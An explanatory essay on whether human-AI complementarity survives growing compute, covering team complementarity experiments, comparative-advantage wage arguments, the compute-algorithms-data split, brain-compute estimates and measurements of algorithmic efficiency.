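# Human Complementarity with AI as Compute Grows, and the Division of Intelligence into Compute, Algorithms and Data

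## The question and the ideas it rests on

Human-AI complementarity is the idea that a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do better together than either would alone. Psychologists and computer scientists test it in experiments where people label images or judge texts with a machine's advice. Economists ask a related question about wages and output. Both lines of research have to account for the growth of compute, the amount of calculation used to make and run an AI system. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or multiplication. Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI, says in its essay *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that the world's supply of compute routinely doubles every few years. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report*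 that AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, betting that computing power will continue to matter.

If that growth continues, will adding a person still improve the result? People don't check a calculator's multiplication by hand, but they still have to decide what to multiply. The dispute is over how much work will become like the multiplication, where a person adds nothing, and how much the remaining work will pay.

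### Fitts and Licklider

The question is older than modern AI. In 1950, ten psychologists began planning research for American air traffic control and had to consider which jobs should go to pilots and controllers and which to machines. Their answer was a list in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951). The list is now usually named after Paul Fitts, the volume's editor, but it can't be firmly attributed to him because the group declined to assign credit for particular chapters.

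| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| detecting very faint light or sound | responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| perceiving patterns of light or sound | repetitive, routine tasks |
| improvising and using flexible procedures | storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| storing a great deal for long periods and recalling the relevant facts | deductive reasoning, including computation |
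| inductive reasoning | doing many different things at once |
| judgment | |

Fitts and colleagues compared people with the "present-day machines" of 1951 and warned that nobody could foresee what later machines would do. The caution was sensible. Their list included recalling relevant facts from a large store among human strengths, but Bengio and colleagues describe AI systems that write computer code and answer expert-level questions in science, which is hard to do without such recall.

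In the same volume, Fitts and colleagues doubted that a person could supervise automatic equipment and take over when it failed. People with little to do get bored and inattentive, and someone who takes over in an emergency needs to have been following the traffic already. They suggested that machines monitor people instead.

Nine years later the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, proposed that a person and a computer work through a problem together in real time, as two colleagues would, rather than just divide the jobs between them. He had recorded his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He searched for information, plotted graphs and spent hours converting other people's measurements into a comparable form. He thought computers could take over that work, while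 people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, judge the results and deal with the rare situations that no program covered.

Licklider conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, after a "fairly long interim" of joint work with people. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. From that he derived five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", which left open whether they would do so later. One practical obstacle in 1960 was the price of compute. A large computer was too fast and too costly to sit idle while one person thought, so many users would have to share it. Cheap compute has removed that obstacle, but it may also end the period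 of joint work.

### Augmentation, team complementarity and economic complementarity

People who say that humans and AI complement each other can mean several things, and they often offer evidence for one meaning as if it supported another.

The weakest claim is augmentation: a person does better with the AI system than without it. That leaves open whether the AI system would do better still with nobody helping. Team complementarity asks for more. The person and the AI system together must make fewer errors than either makes alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write this as an inequality. Let $L_H$, $L_{AI}$ and $L_{HAI}$ be the errors that the person, the AI system and the team make on the same set of cases. Then team complementarity holds when

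$$L_{HAI} < \min\{L_H, L_{AI}\}.$$

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) splits the same requirement into two conditions. The human-machine team must outperform the person working alone, which is augmentation, and it must also outperform the machine working alone.

Augmentation can occur without team complementarity. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), who call team complementarity "synergy", describe an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI system alone 73 per cent, and people with the AI system's advice 69 per cent. The advice improved people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, so there was augmentation. But the team was 4 points less accurate than the AI system alone, so if only accuracy mattered, it would have been better to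 leave the person out.

The experimenters also ran a bird-identification task with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI system of the same accuracy. People alone scored 81 per cent, the AI system 73 and the team 90. The team was more accurate than either alone, so augmentation and team complementarity both hold. The obvious difference between the tasks is that people alone did better than the AI system on birds and worse on reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at telling when to overrule the AI system. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) formalises the worry about timing. In its framework, team complementarity is possible only if an AI system becomes good enough to help a person before it becomes good enough to replace them.

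Most experiments on people working with AI never test the machine alone, so they can't show whether the pair outperforms it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 measured effects of working with generative AI, and only 171 came with a score for the AI system alone. Augmentation, the improvement over a person working alone, is still the right measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. But it is weak evidence of whether a person is worth adding when the machine could do the job unaided.

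Ferrario and colleagues describe the limits of team complementarity as a measure. People can check the inequality only after the correct answers are known, so it can't guide them while they are deciding. It is also purely relative, so a poor judge and a poor machine can satisfy it by doing slightly better together than either does alone. The test is also pass or fail, so a team that avoids one error in a thousand passes just as a team that halves its errors does, however many extra hours the work takes.

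In economics, two inputs to production are complements when more of one raises the value of an extra unit of the other. Compute and human work are complements in this sense if more compute makes an extra hour of human work more valuable. This condition can fail even when a team of a person and a machine always outperforms either one alone, because it concerns how the value of human work changes as compute grows. On the bird images, the team got 17 more right per hundred than the machine alone. Suppose that extra compute raised the machine's accuracy to 90 per cent and the team's to 95 (invented figures). The team would still do better than either member, but the person's contribution would have dropped from 17 extra correct answers per hundred to 5.

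Demand for human work can also rise when AI does a task better without human help. A person who helps a machine detect fake hotel reviews only makes the results worse. But if cheap, accurate detection turned up far more fakes, the people who investigate the culprits might be in greater demand.

Epoch AI uses a textbook production function to show how compute can push wages in either direction:

$$Y = A L^a K^b.$$

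Here $Y$ is total output, $A$ the level of technology, $L$ the amount of labour and $K$ the amount of capital, meaning machines, buildings and other equipment. The exponents $a$ and $b$ are positive and sum to at most 1. In a competitive market the wage equals the output that one more unit of labour adds, which is $aAL^{a-1}K^b$. If $A = 1$, $a = b = \tfrac{1}{2}$, and there are 100 units each of labour and capital, the wage is 0.5. If new computers act as tools and capital grows to 400, the wage doubles to 1. If the computers can do everything a worker does, they count as labour instead, so labour grows to 400 and the wage falls to 0.25.

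So the same hardware can be a complement or a substitute (an input that replaces another), depending on which letter it belongs under. Epoch AI cautions that this simple version could mislead, because AI that can do all human work would probably also speed up construction and invention, which both raise wages.

### Comparative advantage

A common argument is that people would still have work even if machines became better than them at every task, because trade depends on comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than other producers would. The 1951 list compares people and machines on absolute ability, one skill at a time, so it can't be used to decide which of them should do each task.

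The classic illustration comes from Ricardo's *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). In England, a unit of cloth takes 100 men a year to make and a unit of wine takes 120. In Portugal, the cloth takes 90 men and the wine 80. Portugal is better at both, but it gives up 90/80, or about 1.13, units of wine for each unit of cloth it makes, while England gives up only 100/120, or about 0.83. If each country makes one unit of each good, together they use 390 man-years of labor. If England makes both units of cloth and Portugal both units of wine, they use 360. The 30 man-years saved are the gain from trade, and at some rates of exchange between wine and cloth, both countries share in it.

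In a made-up example with a machine in Portugal's place, the machine can write 100 case summaries or 20 contracts in an hour, and a person can write one summary or one contract. Writing a contract takes the machine as long as writing five summaries, but takes the person only as long as writing one, so the person should write contracts. If they trade at three summaries per contract, the person ends the hour with three summaries instead of one, and the machine's owner gives up three summaries for a contract instead of five. Both are better off, although the machine is a hundred times faster at summaries and twenty times faster at contracts.

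Nobody will pay the person more for an hour spent writing the contract than it costs to have the machine write it, which takes three minutes. If machine time rents for $2 an hour, the person can earn at most 10 cents. At $1,000 an hour, the limit is $50. Comparative advantage guarantees that some trade is better than none, but whether anyone could live on the pay depends on the price of compute. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a similar result in a full model of an economy in which compute can do all valuable work. Wages in that model converge to the opportunity cost of the computing resources, meaning the value of what else those resources could have produced.

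People disagree less about the principle itself than their arguments suggest. Epoch AI, which expects wages to fall below subsistence eventually, accepts the gains from trade but says they are compatible with arbitrarily low pay. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, by the economics writer Noah Smith, is more optimistic but claims only that such jobs are possible however good AI gets. The forum post *on comparative advantage and agi* compares human workers with horses, which people still keep, largely for entertainment, but in far smaller numbers than before the car.

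Ricardo also attached a condition that people tend to leave out. He wrote that if capital and labour could move freely, it would be better for English capitalists, and for consumers in both countries, to make both the wine and the cloth in Portugal. In his example, England keeps its cloth trade because owners are reluctant to send their money abroad. An employer choosing between staff and servers has no such reluctance to move money from one to the other.

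### Compute, algorithms and data

Whether compute stays scarce and what people can contribute alongside it both depend on what goes into an AI system. These inputs are commonly divided into data, algorithms and compute, which a detector of fake hotel reviews can illustrate. The data are the examples the detector learns from, in this case reviews labeled genuine or fake. The algorithms are the procedures, including the model's design, the method that adjusts the model until its guesses match the labels, and the way the model then handles a new review. Compute is the arithmetic all this requires. Training compute is used to make the model, and inference compute is used to run it. Algorithmic progress means that the same performance takes less compute than before.

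Compute, algorithms and data interact. Bengio and colleagues report that developers still get better models by training larger ones, but improvements increasingly come from techniques they apply after the initial training. One such technique lets a model spend more compute on intermediate steps before it answers, which has produced particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. The extra inference compute wasn't of much use until someone devised the technique.

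The division matters for people because they contribute unequally to the three parts. Hardly anyone contributes compute by doing arithmetic, but people contribute algorithms when they do research, and data when they write, label, demonstrate or rate. If compute grows while good data stay scarce, people who can produce such data become more valuable. Bengio and colleagues name data, along with energy, as a possible bottleneck before 2030. They also name the opposite possibility, that AI systems start to speed up AI research itself. Compute could then be used to develop algorithms, and the value of an hour of a researcher's work would face the same limit as that of a contract writer's.

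Supplying an ingredient also differs from doing the job. Once people have marked the reviews, every later version of the detector can use the marks, and anyone with the hardware can run a published algorithm. People may therefore account for a large share of past progress in AI and still add little to the next hour of a system's work.

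## Ways of dividing intelligence into factors, for machines and for people

People divide intelligence into factors for different reasons. Policymakers want to know what a country needs in order to build AI. Forecasters want to separate progress due to bigger computers, which is fairly easy to project, from progress due to new ideas. A scheme that also covers people helps in working out what they can still add, because it allows a comparison between how much of each factor a person has and how much a machine's owner can buy.

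### Three inputs to AI progress

Ben Buchanan called compute, algorithms and data the "AI triad" in *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* (2020), published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Computer scientists had long used the same division. Buchanan was writing for policymakers, so he summarised modern AI in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." He thought the division would help them see what AI could do for them and which promises were hype.

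Buchanan's example is GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator. The engineers collected almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of text. They designed a model with about 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and trained it on powerful computers for days. Buchanan contrasts this with older "expert systems", in which programmers wrote human knowledge directly into the machine. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, relied heavily on advice from grandmasters. In a system that learns, an expert's knowledge mostly has to enter as data.

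Bengio and colleagues use the same three inputs to project AI capabilities to 2030. They consider both the quantity and the quality of data, including synthetic data generated by AI systems. By their definition, algorithmic advances can give systems new abilities as well as save compute. Their example of greater efficiency is GPT-5, which does better than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, although OpenAI probably used less compute to train it.

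Human work appears in neither list. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) include it indirectly in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In their baseline model, researchers and existing AI systems together produce better algorithms, which combine with training compute to produce more capable AI systems. A fuller version adds data as an input to capability and compute for experiments as an input to research.

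### Compute as a local unit of intelligence

Barak (2023), in *The (local) unit of intelligence is FLOPs*, proposed measuring the intelligence of AI models in compute, much as people measure wealth in money. Within one place and time, someone with more dollars is generally richer, though dollars are a poor guide to wealth across countries or centuries. Similarly, Barak argues that of two language models with the same general design, both trained following the same good practice, the one that took more FLOP to train is more intelligent. He suggests that the number of neurons is a similar measure within the genus *Homo*. He does not propose a single scale for ranking people, elephants and GPT-4.

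When Barak wrote, developers spent over 99.9 per cent of training steps on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text, and very few on the fine-tuning that turned the result into a helpful chatbot. Yet he notes that small, well-tuned chatbots could compete reasonably well with models that had ten times the parameters and roughly 100 times the training compute. He explains this by separating intelligence from usefulness, with pretraining supplying the intelligence and fine-tuning directing it.

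With that distinction, the unit remains valid but is less informative for employers deciding whom or what to employ, because they pay for useful work and a hundredfold difference in compute could apparently produce only a modest difference in usefulness. GPT-5's advantage over GPT-4.5 doesn't refute Barak either, since his unit applies only within one "place and time" and OpenAI's methods had changed between the two models. But methods in AI change so often that a "place and time" may last only a year or two.

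### Efficiency as a residual

To compare models from different years, forecasters need something like an adjustment for inflation. The usual accounting identity is

$$C = A \times T,$$

where $T$ is training compute, $A$ is algorithmic efficiency relative to some reference date, and $C$ is effective compute, which serves as an index of capability. Cunningham and colleagues treat capability as a function of the product $A \times T$, which is safer, because doubling a model's effective compute needn't double what it can do. They define $A$ as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. By one measure they give, the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so $A$ rose 700-fold.

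Suppose that a model needed $10^{24}$ FLOP to reach a certain test score in 2022, and that a new model needs only $10^{23}$ to reach it in 2024. Efficiency has risen tenfold, so $A = 10$ with 2022 as the reference date. If a company then uses $10^{25}$ FLOP to train a model with 2024 methods, its effective compute is $10 \times 10^{25} = 10^{26}$ FLOP, the amount a model trained with 2022 methods would have needed to match it. Usually nobody has trained that 2022-style model, so the figure is an extrapolation.

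The equation holds by construction, because nobody measures $A$ directly. Researchers measure capability and training compute, and $A$ is whatever makes the two sides equal. In growth rates,

$$g_A = g_C - g_T.$$

Economists measure technology in the same way. In the production function $Y = AL^aK^b$, they count output, labour and capital, and calculate $A$ as $Y/(L^aK^b)$. RAND, the American research organisation, describes this quantity, total factor productivity, as the "residual" growth that remains after increases in hours and capital, and as the best available proxy for technological progress and efficiency. It is a proxy because it also includes the effects of anything the economists failed to count. The $A$ of AI progress likewise includes better data, uncounted compute and errors in the tests, as well as new algorithms.

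### When the factors can be separated

The division between $A$ and $T$ has a single answer only if a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Suppose instead that a method halves the compute needed for a small model but cuts it to a tenth for a large one. A company that adopts the method once and then keeps buying chips will seem to make algorithmic progress every year, even if it adopts no other new method. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* illustrates the assumption of constant proportional savings with two parallel lines on a graph of capability against compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes the same assumption because it lacks the data to test it, but the training experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that the largest gains do depend on scale.

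This division also requires capability to be a single thing, or at least its parts to improve together. A method could cut the compute needed to pass programming tests by 90% but barely reduce the compute needed to negotiate a contract. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with improving algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. In their model, narrow capabilities can accelerate without broad ones doing so.

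Some advances don't fit the identity because they allow tasks that the old method couldn't do with any amount of compute, which makes the compute saving infinite. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), puts training on human feedback and the ability to handle images in this group. Byrnes says he has never trained a large language model (LLM), but his essay is useful for sorting out what people count as algorithmic progress.

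One of his examples concerns double counting. A company's chips do 60 per cent of the arithmetic they are capable of. The company buys more chips but has trouble connecting them, and the figure falls to 40 per cent. Its engineers then get it back to 60, which makes the chips 1.5 times as productive. Overall, though, the company has more chips running at the same rate of use as before, which an outsider would record as growth in compute. Anyone who multiplies that growth by a further 1.5 for better algorithms has counted the engineers' work twice.

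Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can cause a bigger distortion. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of a model called BERT while using 3 per cent of its training compute. The 3 per cent leaves out the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT was trained to imitate, so the apparent gain in efficiency of more than thirtyfold is overstated. Distillation also reduces the compute needed for an existing ability without giving developers a better model than the best one they already have, so the saving isn't equivalent to having thirty times the compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves distilled models out of its data for this kind of reason.

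Even a clean division wouldn't show what would have happened if one factor had stopped growing. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a shortage of chips could slow the growth of $A$ as well as $T$. Data and algorithms also depend on each other. Developers now improve models by giving them problems with checkable answers and rewarding correct solutions. The problems are data and the reward procedure is an algorithm, and neither would have improved the models much without the other.

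### Data inside the residual

According to Epoch AI, the best argument that most "algorithmic" progress is really progress in data comes from the researcher Beren Millidge. Early language models learned from barely filtered web pages. Developers now process their text heavily, generate much of it with other models and tailor it to the tasks they care about. Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025. Epoch AI also says that OpenAI and Anthropic are spending billions on data, including simulated environments in which models practise.

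The models' designs have changed less than their measured efficiency. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, which would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times more efficient. The visible changes in design hardly seem enough to explain that. But Epoch AI isn't sure that data explains the rest. Some studies that try to exclude models relying on distillation or synthetic data still find very fast progress.

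Byrnes has worked through one case in numbers. Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. Seven years later, the small open model nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, which is about 600 times cheaper. Byrnes suggests that this might break down as

$$600 = 6 \times 5 \times 2.5 \times 8,$$

with a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning the software to the hardware and 8 from better data. Hardware aside, that leaves a hundredfold gain, of which data would supply about 45 per cent on a logarithmic scale. These are guesses, which he offers to show that his account is plausible. Better data is certainly a reasonable candidate, because GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and nanochat learned from a careful selection of educational pages. A test of reasoning and knowledge favours a model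 with that kind of schooling. A test of familiarity with Reddit links might not.

Separating data from algorithms makes visible some human work that the two-factor identity counts as algorithmic progress, such as experts writing problems and model answers. But AI systems also write training data, so better data doesn't always mean more human work. Data quality is also hard to measure except by its effect on the finished model, which would make it another residual. Distinguishing the effects of better data from those of better algorithms takes an experiment, such as training an old design on new data.

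### Stored knowledge and capacity for thought

What a model can do depends both on how developers made it and on how much it thinks before answering. Psychologists make a similar distinction between crystallized intelligence, meaning accumulated knowledge and skill, and fluid intelligence, the ability to work out something new. Reciting multiplication tables takes only crystallized intelligence, while proving a new theorem takes both kinds, because a mathematician who had to rederive every known result would never get to the new one.

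For machines, the distinction can be more exact. Let $P(k)$ be a system's performance on a task with $k$ units of inference compute. Its stored knowledge gives it $P(k_0)$, its performance with hardly any computation, such as a single pass through the network. Its capacity for thought adds $P(k) - P(k_0)$. That gain depends on how the system uses the compute, such as by searching through possible moves or writing out intermediate steps.

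Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and stays dry until it is drowned. A system that responds immediately answers "a sugar cube" and makes up reasons why that fits. A reasoning system considers a pencil and a candle, rejects both and settles on a coffee bean. Both systems were presumably trained on plenty of text about coffee, but the reasoning system used more compute to compare the clues with what it had learned.

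Thinking can also produce new knowledge. Barak describes how the first programs to learn Go and chess this way studied human games, then played against themselves and learned from the most successful games. Eventually they no longer needed the human games. Compute could replace this human data because the rules of a game determine who has won. Barak didn't know what the equivalent would be for language in general, though he imagined models writing scientific papers and reviewing each other's work. According to Bengio and colleagues, models can now propose solutions to problems in mathematics and programming, check them and learn from the correct ones.

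People also turn thought into knowledge, but each person has limited time to think and has to explain what they learn before others know it. A company can get more thought from a machine by renting more chips, and every copy has what the machine learned in training.

### The computing power of a brain

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating how many FLOP per second would be enough to do what a brain does. The first counts the arithmetic needed to imitate the brain's mechanisms in enough detail. The second starts with a part of the brain whose job machines can already roughly do, such as the retina, and scales up the compute they need to the whole brain. The third sets an upper bound using the brain's energy use and the minimum energy that computation physically requires.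 The fourth, which Carlsmith discusses only briefly, starts from the rate at which parts of the brain communicate.

He gives most weight to the method based on imitating the brain's mechanisms, which yields estimates between $10^{13}$ and $10^{17}$ FLOP per second, a 10,000-fold range. He thinks $10^{15}$ is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that the task requires more than $10^{21}$ at under 10 per cent. He stresses that neuroscientists have no consensus on how much is needed. In 2020 a chip that cost about $10,000 could do roughly $10^{14}$ FLOP per second, so ten of them would have reached his central figure of $10^{15}$.

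Hardware of that speed would still need the right software, enough memory and fast connections before it could think like a person. Carlsmith's figures also don't cover training. He mentions an image classifier that uses about $10^{10}$ FLOP to label a picture but took about $10^{19}$ to train, a billion times as much.

A human upbringing can be roughly compared with a training run. Thirty years is about $10^9$ seconds, so running a system at $10^{15}$ FLOP per second for that long would take $10^{24}$ FLOP, or between $10^{22}$ and $10^{26}$ across Carlsmith's range. Bengio and colleagues think the largest training runs have now passed $10^{26}$ FLOP. On these numbers, developers already use at least as much compute to train one model as a brain-like system would use from birth to age thirty, and probably about a hundred times as much. If people are still better at some things, it probably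 isn't because they have had more compute.

In a comment on the forum post *Brain Efficiency*, its author reaches a similar conclusion about running costs. He estimates that about 1,000 graphics chips could run 1,000 copies of a brain-sized network, so the missing piece is knowledge of the right algorithms. Each copy might use a kilowatt, making it 100 times less energy-efficient than a brain. He doesn't think this inefficiency would protect human workers, because they cost 10,000 to 100,000 times as much as the energy they run on.

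The computing capacity of a brain is fixed, whatever the true figure is. In terms of $A \times T$, a person's $T$ grows only with age, while a company can multiply a machine's $T$ by building data centres. People can still raise their own $A$ by learning better methods, and they can work in larger groups.

### A lifetime of words

People also learn from far less data. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) points out that a person has much less than a million hours of experience to learn from. GPT-3 trained on over 400 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At 150 words a minute, a person would have to speak continuously for over 5,000 years to produce that much text.

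Even if people talked to a child at that speed for 16 hours a day, she would have heard at most about 950 million words by her eighteenth birthday. GPT-3 had over 400 times as many. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the public internet holds about $10^{13}$ tokens of high-quality text and say that developers already train on datasets approaching that size. That is about 10,000 times the child's maximum. Real children hear much less, so the real ratios are larger.

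But the comparison leaves out most of what a child learns from, including what she sees, touches and moves. The models also learn much more than any one adult knows, including law, chemistry and programming. So the ratio doesn't measure how much better humans are at learning the same thing, though it shows that fluent language doesn't require trillions of words.

### Griffiths's three limits

Griffiths, a psychologist and computer scientist at Princeton University, argues that much of what is distinctive about human intelligence comes from having to solve problems with limited time, computation and communication.

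Limited time forces people to learn from little data. Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger wouldn't have survived long enough to collect them. Learning from a few examples requires strong inductive biases, which are all the influences on a learner's conclusions other than the data. A newborn gazelle relies on inductive bias to run soon after birth, whereas a robot that learns to move its joints by trial and error relies on data. Machines can usually learn with weaker biases because their owners can collect more data, and Griffiths notes that collecting more data has often worked better than trying to build in good biases.

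Limited computation forces people to break problems into parts and reuse old solutions. With enough calculation, any scrambled Rubik's cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions have little structure, and listing them would take a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves. They work through intermediate goals, such as completing one side, and their methods fit in a short booklet. Go experts have found some computer moves alien, and Griffiths thinks this is because the moves slightly improve the chance of winning much later without serving any recognisable intermediate goal.

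Limited communication means nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another. People make up for this with language, teaching, writing and institutions such as scientific journals, which let one generation build on the work of the last. Machines can directly transfer data or what they have learned. For example, if a robot uploads its experience of a tiger before the tiger destroys it, other robots still learn from that experience.

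The limits make each other worse. A person with little time can't compensate by adding computation, and poor communication makes it harder to use other people's computation. Griffiths concludes that machines without these constraints may have a different kind of intelligence. He expects machines to resemble people more when they face the same constraints, as a space probe would if it had little power and a slow connection to Earth.

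Developments since 2020 support part of Griffiths's argument. Today's reasoning systems break problems into smaller steps, as people do, although their owners have vastly more compute than in 2020. Even a large amount of compute is finite, so no system can search every path through a difficult proof. But dividing a problem into parts is therefore no longer a distinctively human strength. And even where human and machine intelligence do differ, the argument doesn't show that the human kind produces better results. A person who solves the cube in 50 moves has found an impressive way around the limits of a brain, but a computer with the table needs fewer moves.

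### Learning from few examples

The data gap supports a hopeful argument that people should keep a comparative advantage in jobs that offer only a few examples, because they need fewer examples than machines to learn. A new manager, for instance, has a few weeks to find out what each member of her team wants and whom they trust. What she learns about one colleague may not help with the next, and when somebody leaves she has to start again. How long this advantage would last depends on why people need so few examples.

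The brain may have a better learning algorithm. If so, people would keep their advantage only until researchers found an equally good one, which anyone with a computer could then run. Byrnes expects a later kind of AI that wouldn't depend on training data for its abilities and would need very little compute to learn. Nobody has built such a system, and the advantage might last two years or fifty.

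Another possibility is that people inherit much of what they need. Griffiths suggests viewing evolution as a kind of pretraining on much more data, with a lifetime of learning as only the final stage. If so, it would be fairer to compare a child with a model that has finished pretraining than to count a machine's examples from the start of pretraining and a person's only from birth. Pretrained models can learn new skills from much less data. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples. However, stronger models generated those examples, so the result doesn't show that a model could learn as much from 1,000 ordinary experiences.

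Machines can also acquire inductive biases of their own through metalearning, or learning to learn. One method, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, looks for starting parameters $\theta$ from which a network can learn many different tasks quickly. For each task $t$, the network takes a small step that reduces its error $\mathcal{L}_t$:

$$\phi_t = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_t(\theta).$$

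Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_t(\theta)$ is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and $\phi_t$ contains the parameters after the step. An outer loop then adjusts $\theta$ to minimise the total error after these steps, $\sum_t \mathcal{L}_t(\phi_t)$, which favours starting points from which a little learning produces low error. Griffiths compares the outer loop to evolution and the steps within each task to learning during a lifetime. The method requires many training tasks, and the bias it produces suits similar tasks. The method shifts much of the need for data to an earlier stage, as evolution may have done for people.

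Another possible explanation is the kind of data people get. Griffiths notes that people choose what to learn from when they can, and that teachers give them especially good examples. The nanochat case fits this explanation. A model that learned from selected educational pages matched GPT-2 for a tiny fraction of the cost, and Byrnes attributes the largest share of the saving to better data. Developers can select and write better lessons for machines, but some of what people learn from first-hand experience may be harder to supply.

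All of these explanations could be partly true, and we can't tell them apart by counting words. A more informative experiment would give a machine only what a child sees, hears and does. If the machine learned as much as the child, the kind of data would explain most of the human advantage. If it learned far less, the advantage would have to come from the algorithm or the inheritance.

People can need fewer examples than a machine and still cost more to train. If training one person for a job costs $2,000 and training a machine costs $1 million (invented figures), the person is 500 times cheaper for a single post. But every new employee has to learn the job, while the machine's owner can copy what it has learned at almost no cost, so the machine costs less to train once there are more than 500 identical posts. If cheaper compute cuts the machine's training cost to $100,000, that threshold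 falls to 50. The human advantage is safer when every post is different, as with the manager's team, because the owner can't spread the cost over many copies. It still shrinks if pretraining has already taught the machine most of what teams have in common.

Cheaper compute helps less when there are few examples to learn from. Griffiths gives particle physics and cosmology as examples of sciences where data is very limited, so a good inductive bias matters more than a lot of compute. But if people owe their biases to evolution, those biases should work best on problems their ancestors faced, such as reading other people's intentions or recognising animals. They may be of little use for interpreting a faint signal from the early universe.

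## Estimates from published models and laboratories' records

People supply AI with algorithms and data but hardly any computation, so the importance of their past contribution depends partly on how much of AI's progress came from compute. The cheapest way to estimate this is to study existing models. Researchers compare the models' capability, training compute and release dates, and attribute to efficiency the progress that compute doesn't explain.

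### How a retrospective estimate works

The researchers first need a common scale of capability. AI models outgrow benchmarks, the standard tests of their abilities, within a few years or even months, and a test that was hard for GPT-2 can't separate GPT-5 from its rivals. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* links the tests through models that took several of them. It assumes that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

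$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (Q_m - D_b)\big),$$

where $Q_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. With $\alpha_b = 1$, a model one unit better scores 73 per cent, and a model two units better scores 88. A computer searches for the values that best fit 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

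The next step is to find each model's training compute, which often nobody outside the company knows, so researchers have to estimate it. Then they fit a line that relates capability to effective compute, $A \times T$:

$$Q = k \ln(A \times T) = k \ln T + k \ln A.$$

The slope $k$ measures how much capability rises for a given increase in compute. Once the researchers have $k$, they can subtract the part of capability due to compute, $k \ln T$, leaving efficiency.

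If training compute grows 5-fold in a year and efficiency grows 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold. Because the two factors multiply, each one's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total. Compute's share is $\ln 5 / \ln 15$, or 59 per cent, and efficiency's is the other 41 per cent.

Estimating $k$ requires models that differ in compute but not in method. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has enough data on only three such families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. Their average $k$ is 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. The best models have been improving by about 0.55 units a year. Among leading models that weren't distilled from larger ones, efficiency accounts for 0.297 units a year, roughly half of that improvement. At that rate, $A$ grows by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6,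 each year.

That sixfold figure depends heavily on twelve models from one company. With the slope from LLaMA 2 alone, efficiency grows 4-fold a year, and with the slope from LLaMA 3.1 it grows 20-fold. When extra compute improves models little within a family, more of the improvement between families has to come from efficiency. Allowing for statistical error as well, the estimates range from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold.

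### Threefold or sixtyfold

Epoch AI collected the published estimates and found that their error bars range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Limited data explains much of the spread, but the estimates also measure different things.

The highest recent figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, the author took the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to show how fast the compute needed was falling. The median line gives a 16-fold fall per year. An average weighted by the author's judgment gives about 60-fold, which would halve the compute needed every two months. For the following year, the author expected perhaps 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure was between 2-fold and 200-fold.

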